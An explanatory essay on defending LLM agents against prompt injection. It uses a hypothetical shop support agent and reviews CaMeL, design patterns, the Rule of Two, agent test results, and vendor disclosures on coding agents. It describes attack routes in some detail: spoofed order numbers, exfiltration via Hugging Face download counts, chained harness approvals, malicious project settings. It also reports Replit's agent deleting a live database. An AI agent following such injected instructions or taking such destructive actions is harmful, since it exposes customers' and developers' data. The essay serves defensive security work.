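### A six-cell test of the support agent

A test can separate the effects of configuration and effort by trying every combination of the two. For the shop, the tester would set up three versions of the support agent, all with the same model and invented customer records:

- The naive version is the one the developer built, with an administrator's credential and an email tool that can write to anyone.
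- The documented version has default settings plus every protection recommended in the instructions for its parts, following Pasquini and colleagues' rule. Suppose these are a database login that can read but not change records, and an email tool that can only reply.
- The hardened version requires customers to log in, and its database tool returns only their own orders.

Each version faces two attackers with the same 20 goals. Thirteen of the goals are to obtain other customers' data, six are to change or delete orders, and one is to get the agent to promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. The fixed attacker sends 100 emails per goal, all written before the test. The adaptive attacker also sends 100 per goal, but it starts with a few of the fixed ones and rewrites the rest based on the agent's replies. Because both send the same number of emails, any difference in their results comes from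 adapting.

The tester restores the records before attempting each goal, so one attack can't affect the next. A program checks the database and outgoing mail to see whether the attack succeeded, and a person reads the replies for promises of refunds. The tester also sends each version 200 genuine customer questions. All the results in this table are invented.

| Version | Goals reached, fixed attacker | Goals reached, adaptive attacker | Genuine questions answered |
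|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 92% |
| Documented | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 91% |
| Hardened | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 80% |

Different comparisons within the table answer different questions.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Can an unskilled attacker break what the developer built? | Naive version, fixed attacker, on its own |
| How much would following the instructions have helped? | Naive and documented versions, same attacker |
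| Do the documented protections stop only familiar attacks? | Fixed and adaptive attackers, documented version |
| What does expert design add? | Documented and hardened versions, adaptive attacker |
| How well does a defended agent resist a capable attacker? | Hardened version, adaptive attacker, on its own |

The straw-man objection is that people treat the answer to the first question as an answer to the last. In these invented results, following the instructions prevents nine successes by the fixed attacker but only five by the adaptive one. The read-only login rules out all six goals that involve changing orders, but the adaptive attacker can still have customers' data sent in a reply. The hardened version prevents that too, leaving only the refund promise. It also answers fewer genuine questions, since some customers write without logging in, so the shop's owner would have to decide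 whether the extra security is worth that.

The tester should repeat all six combinations with a second model. If the naive version did much better with the new model, its security would depend on the model's refusals and could disappear if the model were changed again.

The six results don't show how many shops are in danger, because that depends on how many use each version. If 60 per cent of shops used the naive version, 30 per cent the documented one and 10 per cent the hardened one, the adaptive attacker would achieve 78.5 per cent of the goals on average. If the naive and hardened shares were swapped, the average would be 33.5 per cent. These shares are also invented, and only a survey of the agents that shops use could provide real ones.

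## Can safe defaults and system design protect an inexpert builder?

In the six-cell test, someone who had thought about attackers built the hardened support agent. A small shop may not employ such a person. Its developer would then need tools that provide much of the same protection without requiring them to understand the attacks.

Web developers can already use parameterised queries, also called prepared statements, which block SQL injection even if the developer has never heard of it. Browsers also protect people who know nothing about security by stopping each website from accessing other sites' data. The browsers built into coding tools lost some of this protection when the tools' makers relaxed the usual rules.

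An inexpert builder may not use a safe option, so the default settings should protect users when the builder changes nothing. Nearly a third of the Chrome extensions that Carlini and colleagues reviewed had a flaw because the developer had ignored a simple precaution. Developers had to remember that precaution each time, whereas browsers separate websites by default. Parameterised queries were once easy to forget too, and SQL injection became rare only after defaults improved.

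### Rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a reference monitor outside the model should check every action the agent proposes, so that security does not depend on how the model behaves. This requirement is called complete mediation. Suppose the shop's monitor lets the email tool write only to the customer who sent the original message. If the agent can also run a script that connects to the mail server, it can use the script to email other people.

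Complete mediation is harder for agents than for most programs because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. It might send an email through a tool, a shell command or clicks in a browser. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" also does not translate directly into commands and clicks, a problem the paper calls the semantic gap.

Permissions alone wouldn't stop the theft of the shop's customer list anyway, because the agent is allowed both to read orders and to send email. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent uses it. For example, a label could list who may read an order. Nobody can reliably tell which of a model's inputs influenced its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. If R is the set of people who may read something, then:

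R(output) = R(input 1) ∩ R(input 2) ∩ … ∩ R(input n)

Suppose the agent has read the public returns policy and Ann's order, which Ann and the shop's staff may read. The monitor will let it send a reply to Ann. If the agent has also read Ben's order, only the staff may read its output, so the monitor blocks the reply to Ann even if it mentions only her parcel. The monitor checks the labels, not the wording, so an attacker can't get data past it by encoding or disguising the data.

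The drawback is that an agent that has read many sources may end up unable to write to anyone. The paper calls this label explosion. Established systems allow two kinds of exception. Declassification releases particular sensitive information, such as an average delivery time calculated from everyone's orders, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Someone has to decide when to allow each exception, and a careless one could allow the leak again.

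### Would a robust model be enough?

Some builders would rather rely on a model that resists prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training and model-based filters can stop many attacks, and that outside controls cost money and make agents less useful, but it gives two reasons not to rely on the model alone. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so permission shouldn't depend on how a model interprets them. Second, models can behave differently from one run to the next, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may fail when an attacker changes the wording. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can develop text against each model separately and combine it to get past both.

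The first reason also counts against written policies because, as the paper concedes, a policy can fail to express what its author wanted. The second reason is stronger because someone can inspect a written rule before anything goes wrong. Also, if the monitor works correctly, removing a permission never allows an action that the policy used to forbid, a guarantee that retraining a model doesn't offer.

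But a robust model doesn't require inexpert builders to write any rules, an advantage the paper doesn't consider. Choosing a more resistant model may be the most useful precaution the shop's developer can take in five minutes. It might even be enough for an agent that can't do anything irreversible, but it isn't for one with an administrator's credential, because a single failure could expose every customer.

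### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines a fixed plan with labels on data. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts. Applied to the shop, with a standing instruction to answer each email using the sender's order details, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The planning model reads the instruction and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it to the sender.
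2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Whenever the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer, such as an order number, where the planning model can't see it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it.
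5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A stranger's request for every customer's records now reaches only the quarantined model. The request can't add a query or a second email, because the program has already been written. But the stranger can still change the values the program uses, for example by giving Ben's order number as their own. The program would then follow its planned steps, looking up Ben's order and sending the details to the stranger. Only the policy in the last step can prevent this, by blocking the email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the order.

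The fixed program also limits what the agent can do for honest customers. The program can have separate branches, such as one for refunds and another for late parcels, and the email can determine which one runs. But if a customer asks for something the planning model didn't include, the agent can't add a step to handle it.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the protection but find a larger loss in task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

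| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A builder using GPT-5.5 would have lost some usefulness for no measured gain in security, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones. They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so the results measure the effect of the fixed program alone. That set-up would not have blocked the trick with Ben's order number.

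*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested defences on newly generated attack cases, reported an even greater loss of usefulness. CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks. These percentages would fit a test of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have allowed one attack and PromptArmor three. A shop might reasonably choose PromptArmor based on these figures, but PromptArmor depends on a model's judgement, and Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried.

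A builder can also undo CaMeL's protection by connecting agents that each have it. In one test, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address. They then told a coordinating agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague called Julie. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, then included both the summary and the planted text in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats requests as trusted, so it added the extra email to its program.

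All three agents were using CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source, some request makes this kind of attack possible. Their remedy passes data between agents separately from instructions. It stopped every attack in the benchmark but reduced success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. A developer who knows only that each agent is secure would have no reason to look for this remedy.

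### Six patterns, and one for the shop

CaMeL is a complicated way to protect an agent that answers questions about parcels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, some much simpler than CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

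| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick a different action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
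| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the text the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the model's input after acting on it | Influence the action taken before the removal |

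The action selector would suit the shop. The developer lists a few actions, such as sending an order's status, sending the returns policy and passing the email to staff. The model reads the email and outputs only the name of one of them. Ordinary code then finds the sender's latest order, fills in a template and sends it to the address recorded with the order.

This design blocks the theft of the customer list, because none of the available actions does that. It also blocks the unauthorised refund promise that got past the hardened version in the six-cell test, because the model no longer writes text that customers see. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong action, or forge Ann's address to make the shop send her an unwanted email about her own order.

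Customers with unusual questions, such as whether a parcel will fit through a letterbox, would have to wait for a member of staff. If 70 per cent of emails matched an action on the list, to use an invented figure, staff would have to answer the other 30 per cent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue from case studies and don't measure how much usefulness is lost. The developer also has to choose safe actions for the list. If one action changed an order's contact address to one given in the email, a stranger who forged Ann's address could redirect her order details to themselves.

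### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers builders something simpler than a design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers damage, such as when an email causes the agent to delete the shop's orders.

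The support agent has all three properties, and its developer could remove any one of them. Without A, the agent would answer only trusted senders, so it could not serve the shop's customers, who are strangers. Without B, it could explain the returns policy but not say where a parcel is. With C restricted, it could email only trusted recipients unless a person checked the message first, so staff would have to read every reply to a customer. Under the rule, the agent as originally planned should not run unattended.

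The rule is crude because it counts both an administrator's credential and access to a single order as B. The hardened version of the agent breaks the rule even though it can give customers only their own data. Still, an inexpert builder can answer three yes-or-no questions, and would probably find it much harder to write a policy for labelled data. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also warns that the rule doesn't replace least privilege.

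### Four agents with their recommended settings

Pirch and colleagues tested whether personal agents protect the people who install them. They chose the most popular agent on GitHub in each of four groups: agents that put features first (OpenClaw), agents designed for security (IronClaw), agents with as little code as possible (Nanobot) and sandboxed versions of existing agents (NemoClaw). They mostly kept the default settings because they believe a system should be reasonably secure without expert configuration. They made an important exception for Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, and turned it on because the documentation recommends it.

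The tests covered 16 scenarios. In some, the attacker was one of several people allowed to message the agent, and in others the attacker supplied a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The researchers monitored the operating system to see what the agent actually did. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Type of attack | Scenarios | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
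|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files, settings or passwords | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sending messages or fetching any web page | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs or avoiding audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so some of the lower totals come from having fewer features. OpenClaw failed every test, although its documentation includes a threat model. Its security audit detected calls to "eval", a command that runs text as code, only if the brackets were on the same line.

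Sandboxing worked best. OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, failed all five tests of protected files, settings and passwords, while the other three agents together failed only two of their 15. Those two failures let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. Nanobot passed all five, but with a sandbox that a user who never read the documentation would not have had.

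Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and another user got it by asking. In the other, the attacker had the agent send an unsolicited message to a third person. A sandbox protects the computer, but does little to control what an agent does with information and contacts it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise notes that if a company's sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

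These results come from an open model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, the same attacks succeeded in only five of 16 scenarios on OpenClaw and six of the 12 that applied to IronClaw. They didn't adapt the failed OpenClaw attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The rerun still shows that a strong model can make a badly protected agent look about as safe as a well-protected one, but this lasts only until the user switches to a cheaper model.

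### Asking a person

When a design can't rule out an action, builders usually make the agent ask the user first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the public documentation of 21 agents in commercial or widespread use, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. All 21 kept people involved in security decisions. Sixteen let users set limits, such as which folders the agent may use. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. None asked users to label data as trusted or untrusted, and none relied on a model to judge whether each action served the user's original request.

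Wang and colleagues infer that companies found people more reliable than automated checks. Some decisions do need a person. For example, only the user knows whether a folder of old files still matters. But companies may also prefer approval prompts because they are cheap to build and make the user responsible for the outcome. Their survey stops in April 2026 and may already be out of date, since *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of actions with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

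Asking users to approve an agent's actions also works less well than its popularity suggests. Wang and colleagues report that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. Users who tire of them can choose "always allow", and these permissions accumulate. Only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow them. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a development task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox with overly broad access.

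The evidence that people approve agents' requests out of habit is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues have run no user studies and argue largely from how people used to ignore browser warnings. UpGuard's scan found many configuration files that let agents delete files without asking, which suggests that some people would rather not see the prompts. Habitual approval is also likely if attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 were hostile and one of the shop's staff checked 200 replies a day, they would see a hostile one about every 50 days, and approving everything would be the right decision on all the other days.

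Careful reviewers can miss attacks too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe stolen data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Reviewers also find it hard to notice omissions in a reply, or false statements about an order they haven't looked up.

Builders can make approval more useful by requesting it less often. An experimental system called RTBAS requires approval only for risky actions, and Wang and colleagues report that it stopped all targeted attacks in controlled tests while reducing usefulness by 2 per cent. For the shop, ordinary code could send routine replies and hold back any that contain another customer's order number or go to a new address, so staff would see a few suspicious emails instead of hundreds of harmless ones. Browser makers similarly improved certificate warnings by showing fewer of them, simplifying the wording and making the safe choice automatic.

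### Somebody still has to write the policy

Every one of these defences leaves some decisions to a person, and a naive builder may get them wrong.

| Defence | What somebody still has to get right |
|---|---|
| Reference monitor | The policy, and closing every route around the monitor |
| Information-flow labels | Who may read what, and which exceptions to allow |
| CaMeL | The policies, and an exact description of what each tool returns |
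| Action selector | The list of actions and the code behind each one |
| Rule of Two | Which properties the agent has, and who checks its work if it has all three |
| Sandbox | Which files and websites the agent needs |
| Human approval | Which actions to ask about, and reading the requests |

Large companies can have specialists decide what an agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and makes security teams responsible for keeping an agent's tasks within permitted bounds. A small shop has no security team, so these decisions fall to the same developer who chose to give the agent an administrator's credential.

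A language model could write the policy instead, but it may leave rules out. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, a model produced only about 71 per cent of the necessary rules. Many coding agents let users write instructions in a text file instead of formal rules, and the model reads that file along with everything else. The file is easy to write, but it relies on the model to enforce the instructions, and that is the same model an attacker is trying to mislead.

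A monitor enforces the policy it is given, even if that policy is mistaken. Suppose the shop's policy allows order details to go only to the contact address on the order, but also lets customers change that address by email. A stranger first asks the agent to replace Ann's address with their own, then asks about her order. Both actions comply with the policy, so the monitor allows them, and the stranger gets Ann's details. Nikolaou and colleagues can catch some such mistakes by checking a whole plan before it runs, for example to confirm that an approval step comes before a dangerous action. But someone has to specify that approval is necessary, and a check on one plan won't connect two emails that arrive on different days.

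Parameterised queries can protect every website with the same rule, that a visitor's text is never a command. No single rule protects all agents, because an email that counts as theft in one business may be routine in another. But shops need similar things from a support agent, so a company that sells a ready-made one could have an expert write the policy once for thousands of shops. The agent's database tool could take the customer's identity from the login and give the model no way to name a different customer. The developer would then get the most important protection of the hardened version by installing the product.

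The protection would also have to keep working after the developer makes changes. In the earlier example, a careful developer limited the first database tool but forgot to limit a second one that finds parcels by tracking number. A ready-made agent could block any new tool until the developer specified whose data it returns. A developer who forgot would notice while testing with honest customers, because the tool wouldn't work. But a developer in a hurry could still declare that every customer may see everything.

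## Who is expected to fix a builder's mistake?

A hurried developer who uses a tool to give every customer access to every record has made a mistake, but the tool's supplier could have made that mistake harder to make. When researchers report such a problem, the supplier has to decide whether the product or the developer is at fault. Companies that make coding agents have faced this question repeatedly, and several of their answers are public.

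### Flaws and intended behaviour

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. They withheld the agents' names because they were still discussing the problems with the vendors. They considered two attackers. The first can change only files in the project the agent is working on. The second has no access to the computer and relies on the user or the agent to fetch a malicious page. With default settings, five of the agents let an attacker run any command without the user's approval, and four of those five also let the attacker steal files from outside the project.

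The paper lists 15 issues that the researchers reported. Vendors fixed two and gave them public identifiers. The paper's table counts three as duplicates of earlier reports, although its text counts two. The other ten are marked only as reported. The list omits an unstated number of other reports because the vendors considered the behaviour intended and would not change it.

According to Lee and colleagues, the vendors' security rules did not cover attacks that start with something the user does. For example, the user asks the agent to search the web or work on a downloaded project, and the agent finds hostile text there. They reply that the consequences are severe and that these are ordinary things for a user to do.

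The vendors have a better case for holding the user responsible for malicious projects than for web searches. Lee and colleagues accept that someone who controls a whole project is a fairly strong attacker, because such a project can often run harmful code without an agent's help. A developer who downloads and runs a stranger's program has knowingly taken that risk, but someone who asks an agent to look up an error message has not decided to trust whichever page comes up. If a search counts as starting the attack, vendors would be responsible for almost no indirect injections, and users would have to prevent attacks they can't see.

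### Consent to a folder

Some vendors explicitly ask the user whether to trust a folder before the agent starts work in it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in 2026, tested what that consent covers in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, all four read settings files that come with a project and start any helper programs those files name. They ask permission in a single dialogue, in most cases with "yes" already selected, so pressing Enter can let a malicious project run a program with the developer's permissions.

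Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. In its view, a user who agrees to trust a folder consents to the project's entire configuration. It had applied the same principle in an earlier advisory, which GitLab reproduces in its vulnerability database. Claude Code's warning had not made clear that accepting it would let the agent execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic treated this as a flaw and rewrote the warning. It thus accepts responsibility for making the warning clear but leaves the user to decide whether to trust the folder.

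This position is consistent, but users can answer well only if they know what a settings file can do and read the files first. Their approval also lasts, as approval of a skill does. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI treat approval of a folder as approval of every later change to it. Mindgard says the vendors confirmed that this is intended.

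Adversa AI also demonstrated the attack in an automated workflow, where no dialogue appears. If anyone consented, it was the person who set up the workflow, perhaps long before the malicious files existed.

According to SecurityWeek, the researchers propose that Anthropic ignore three particular settings when they come from inside a project, and accept them only from files stored elsewhere. Until then, they advise teams to run Claude Code unattended only on code that somebody has already reviewed. Only Anthropic would have to make the first change, though it might break projects that share these settings for good reasons. The interim advice requires every team to hear about the rule, understand it and keep following it.

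### Patch after patch

Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, tested agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own public code projects. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his talk about the work, he chose these vendors so that nobody could claim not to know how agents work. The agents read each bug report and proposed code change as it arrives. A stranger can submit either, and no person checks each step.

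Meged found that injected text started the attack, but that the flaws were in the harness. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he describes one stage approving a command because it only reads data, and a later stage publishing the result by default. Each decision is sensible alone, but together they can make a secret public. In OpenAI's case, one stage of a workflow could leave behind files that the next stage trusted. OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of locations, so it depended on someone foreseeing which ones mattered.

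Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, one after another, and the company patched each one and paid him a bounty. Each patch changed what counted as safe, and he used that to work out where to look next. Every patch closed the hole he had reported, and Anthropic's workflow ran dozens of checks, so he does not call the patches careless. But in the last round he could still recover secrets without the agent connecting to any of his servers.

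Anthropic appears to have described that last finding in a June 2026 advisory, which GitLab reproduces as *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Claude Code had advance approval to fetch anything from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, including pages that an attacker controlled. The attacker could then secretly receive data through the site's download counts. Anthropic sent a fix to everyone who had automatic updates on.

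The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity (6.5 out of 10) and says that attackers can exploit it reliably only if they can get untrusted content into the model's input. That is hard when a developer is working alone on private code, but when an agent reads bug reports from the public, anyone who can file a report can do it.

Google's April 2026 advisory, reproduced as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has the maximum severity rating of 10 and covers two faults in Gemini CLI. When the agent ran unattended, it trusted whatever folder it was in, even one containing a stranger's proposed changes. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort bug reports from the public. The list therefore did not protect builders who followed this recommendation in that mode, and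 they would have had to test an attack on their own agent to find out.

Meged contrasts how the two companies framed the problem. He says Google called its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model", which identifies the problem as one of design. He argues that paying for each bypass lets a vendor treat every report as a separate bug and consider the matter closed while the underlying weakness remains. Anthropic's advisory fits this description because it covers only one approved site, while Meged's objection applies to any approved site where strangers can publish.

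His argument works better against measuring progress by the number of reports closed than against bounties. The researchers Google credits also reported their findings through its rewards programme, and Google still changed how the agent decides what to trust. Without payment for later rounds, Meged might have stopped after the first, and Anthropic would have known less. But a vendor could close ten reports in a year and learn little if all ten came from the same mistaken assumption. Grouping reports by the assumption that failed would reveal this, whether or not the vendor paid for them.

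He proposes that the harness check again whenever a later stage uses something an earlier stage approved. A command that only reads data would then need another check before its output became public. Because he found the same weakness at three companies, he thinks vendors need to discuss it together.

The vendors' patches also left work for other people. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public code projects. Novee urged companies to review their workflows and limit what the agents' credentials can do. Google's change stopped some existing workflows from loading their settings, and Google warned that others might fail without any message. Owners can restore the old behaviour by changing one setting, but if a workflow handles untrusted input, they should first follow Google's guidance on hardening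 it. The workflow will run again even if they skip the hardening and only change the setting.

### Advice that assumes an expert

Vendors and industry groups also assign security responsibilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Model developers can anticipate how people will use their models, and they have more work to do on defences against injection. Deployers can isolate agents, limit permissions, monitor behaviour and keep logs. Users decide what an agent is for and what it may access, and the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

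The shop's developer, who builds an agent on somebody else's model, is hard to place in this scheme. The brief first describes developers as those who build "the agent or its underlying system", but the duties it lists for them concern the underlying model. The nearest other category is providers of tools and harnesses. The brief defines this category but gives it no duties, even though it calls the harness a natural place to monitor and enforce limits, and Meged's findings were about harnesses. The brief says that guidance should suit whoever controls each part of an agent, so this lack of guidance is a gap by its own standard.

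OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* addresses builders. Some of its advice takes little expertise, such as keeping approval prompts on and choosing a model that resists prompt injection, but even this can be hard to apply. The page recommends GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, though OpenAI has since released newer models. It also tells builders to let end users confirm every operation, including reads, which would defeat the purpose of a support agent meant to answer customers by itself.

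Much of the other advice, from OpenAI and elsewhere, works only for someone who already understands the danger.

| Advice | Source | What the builder has to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access it strictly needs | Frontier Model Forum | Which permissions the task needs and which the agent has |
| Weigh usefulness against security | Frontier Model Forum | What an attacker could do with each permission |
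| Keep untrusted text out of the highest-priority instructions | OpenAI | Which text a stranger can influence |
| Pass only fixed fields between steps | OpenAI | Where free text could carry an instruction |
| Anticipate unintended situations | OpenAI | What might go wrong |
| Harden workflows that read untrusted input | Google, in OSV | Whether strangers can write to what the agent reads |

The shop's developer could read this list and believe the support agent complied, since the agent does need the database and a customer's email looks like a question rather than untrusted input. OpenAI's suggestion of fixed fields comes closest to helping, because a developer can follow it mechanically, for example by passing on only an order number from each email. As with CaMeL, a stranger could still give someone else's order number.

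OpenAI also acknowledges that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked after a builder has taken all these measures. It advises caution about what access to give them, which leaves the hardest decision to the builder.

### What the law requires

Unlike these documents, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is legally binding, and it places most duties on the manufacturer of a product. The act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Under the adopted timetable, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

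A manufacturer must assess a product's risks based on its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. It must then supply the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration. Where applicable, security updates should install automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, give people a way to report them, and support the product for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use it if that is shorter.

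Searching the web and opening downloaded projects are foreseeable uses of a coding agent, so a manufacturer could not leave them out of its assessment just because the user takes the first step. It could still argue that a clear trust dialogue deals with the risk. Regulators have not yet had to decide, because the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027. Meged's findings alone would not have triggered the reporting duty, which requires evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw.

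The Act reaches inexperienced builders unevenly:

- A shop that builds an agent only for its own use has not put a product on the market, so the manufacturer's duties do not apply to it. If the agent handles personal data, the shop must still protect that data under the EU's general data protection law.
- A freelancer who sells the same agent to many shops as software is a manufacturer, however little they know about security.
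- If the freelancer builds it to order for one business, the two can agree to depart from the secure default configuration. A shop owner who doesn't understand the risk could therefore agree to the administrator's credential.
- A service that runs entirely on its supplier's servers is generally outside the Act, unless a product on the market depends on it.

The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes an agent for free has no duties as a manufacturer. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and they do not face the Act's fines. A company that builds a free component into a product it sells has to check that the component doesn't make the product insecure. That check doesn't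 protect people who install a hobbyist's agent directly.

American policy has relied more on persuasion. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six allied countries published joint guidance on making software secure by design and by default. They asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security. They also suggested replacing hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe, with loosening guides, which start from a safe product and explain the risks of relaxing each protection. A builder who never reads the loosening guide is still protected.

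Official guidance specifically on agents is more recent. A May 2026 document from the US National Security Agency covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites it to support the point that the protocol's controls are only as good as their implementation. The US standards agency NIST also asked companies about the security of agents, and Anthropic responded in March 2026.

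### One fix or many

The main argument for putting the burden on vendors is that they can correct a mistake once for everybody. Suppose 100 projects share a dangerous configuration, 70 of their owners hear about it, and 80 per cent of those correct it properly. That leaves 44 projects exposed. If the vendor instead corrects it in an automatic update that reaches 95 projects, only five remain exposed. Relying on owners will usually leave more projects exposed because each owner has to notice the problem, understand it and act. Legal scholars make a similar case for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

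Some flaws can realistically be fixed only by the agent's builder. Four coding agents, for example, never checked whether they had received the reviewed version of a plugin, and their users had already done what the instructions asked. Help Net Security reports that AIR, the firm that found the flaw in May 2026, considers the agents' vendors the only ones who can close it completely. A site that hosts code can block one route of attack by refusing certain names for versions of a project, as GitHub does, but other hosts allow them.

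Builders who rely on vendors for fixes may not get them. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the plugin flaw, but Microsoft had not. Google had withdrawn Gemini CLI instead of repairing it, so existing installations remained exposed. A builder who had rewritten a workflow in response to Google's April advisory depended on an abandoned tool. The Cyber Resilience Act's minimum support period addresses this kind of problem, but only for products within its scope.

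Automatic updates can also carry attacks, as they could with the plugin flaw in Claude Code and Codex. But users who keep software pinned to one version to avoid this also stop receiving the vendor's security fixes, and Google had to advise users who had pinned Gemini CLI to upgrade manually. A vendor can deliver its own security fixes automatically while requiring a new review before an add-on changes.

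Vendors reply that only the deployer knows what an agent may access and whose data it handles. Google cannot tell whether a workflow's input comes from trusted colleagues or from strangers. A model provider doesn't know that the shop's database login belongs to an administrator. If vendors assumed the worst about every deployment, they would break many harmless uses, and people would look for a way to turn the protection off.

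This reply holds for permissions but not for the flaws above. No deployer wants an agent to ignore its list of permitted commands or install a different plugin from the one somebody reviewed. Where the correct behaviour is the same for every deployer, the vendor should provide it. The deployer has to decide which orders the agent may read and who may receive them, because that depends on the business.

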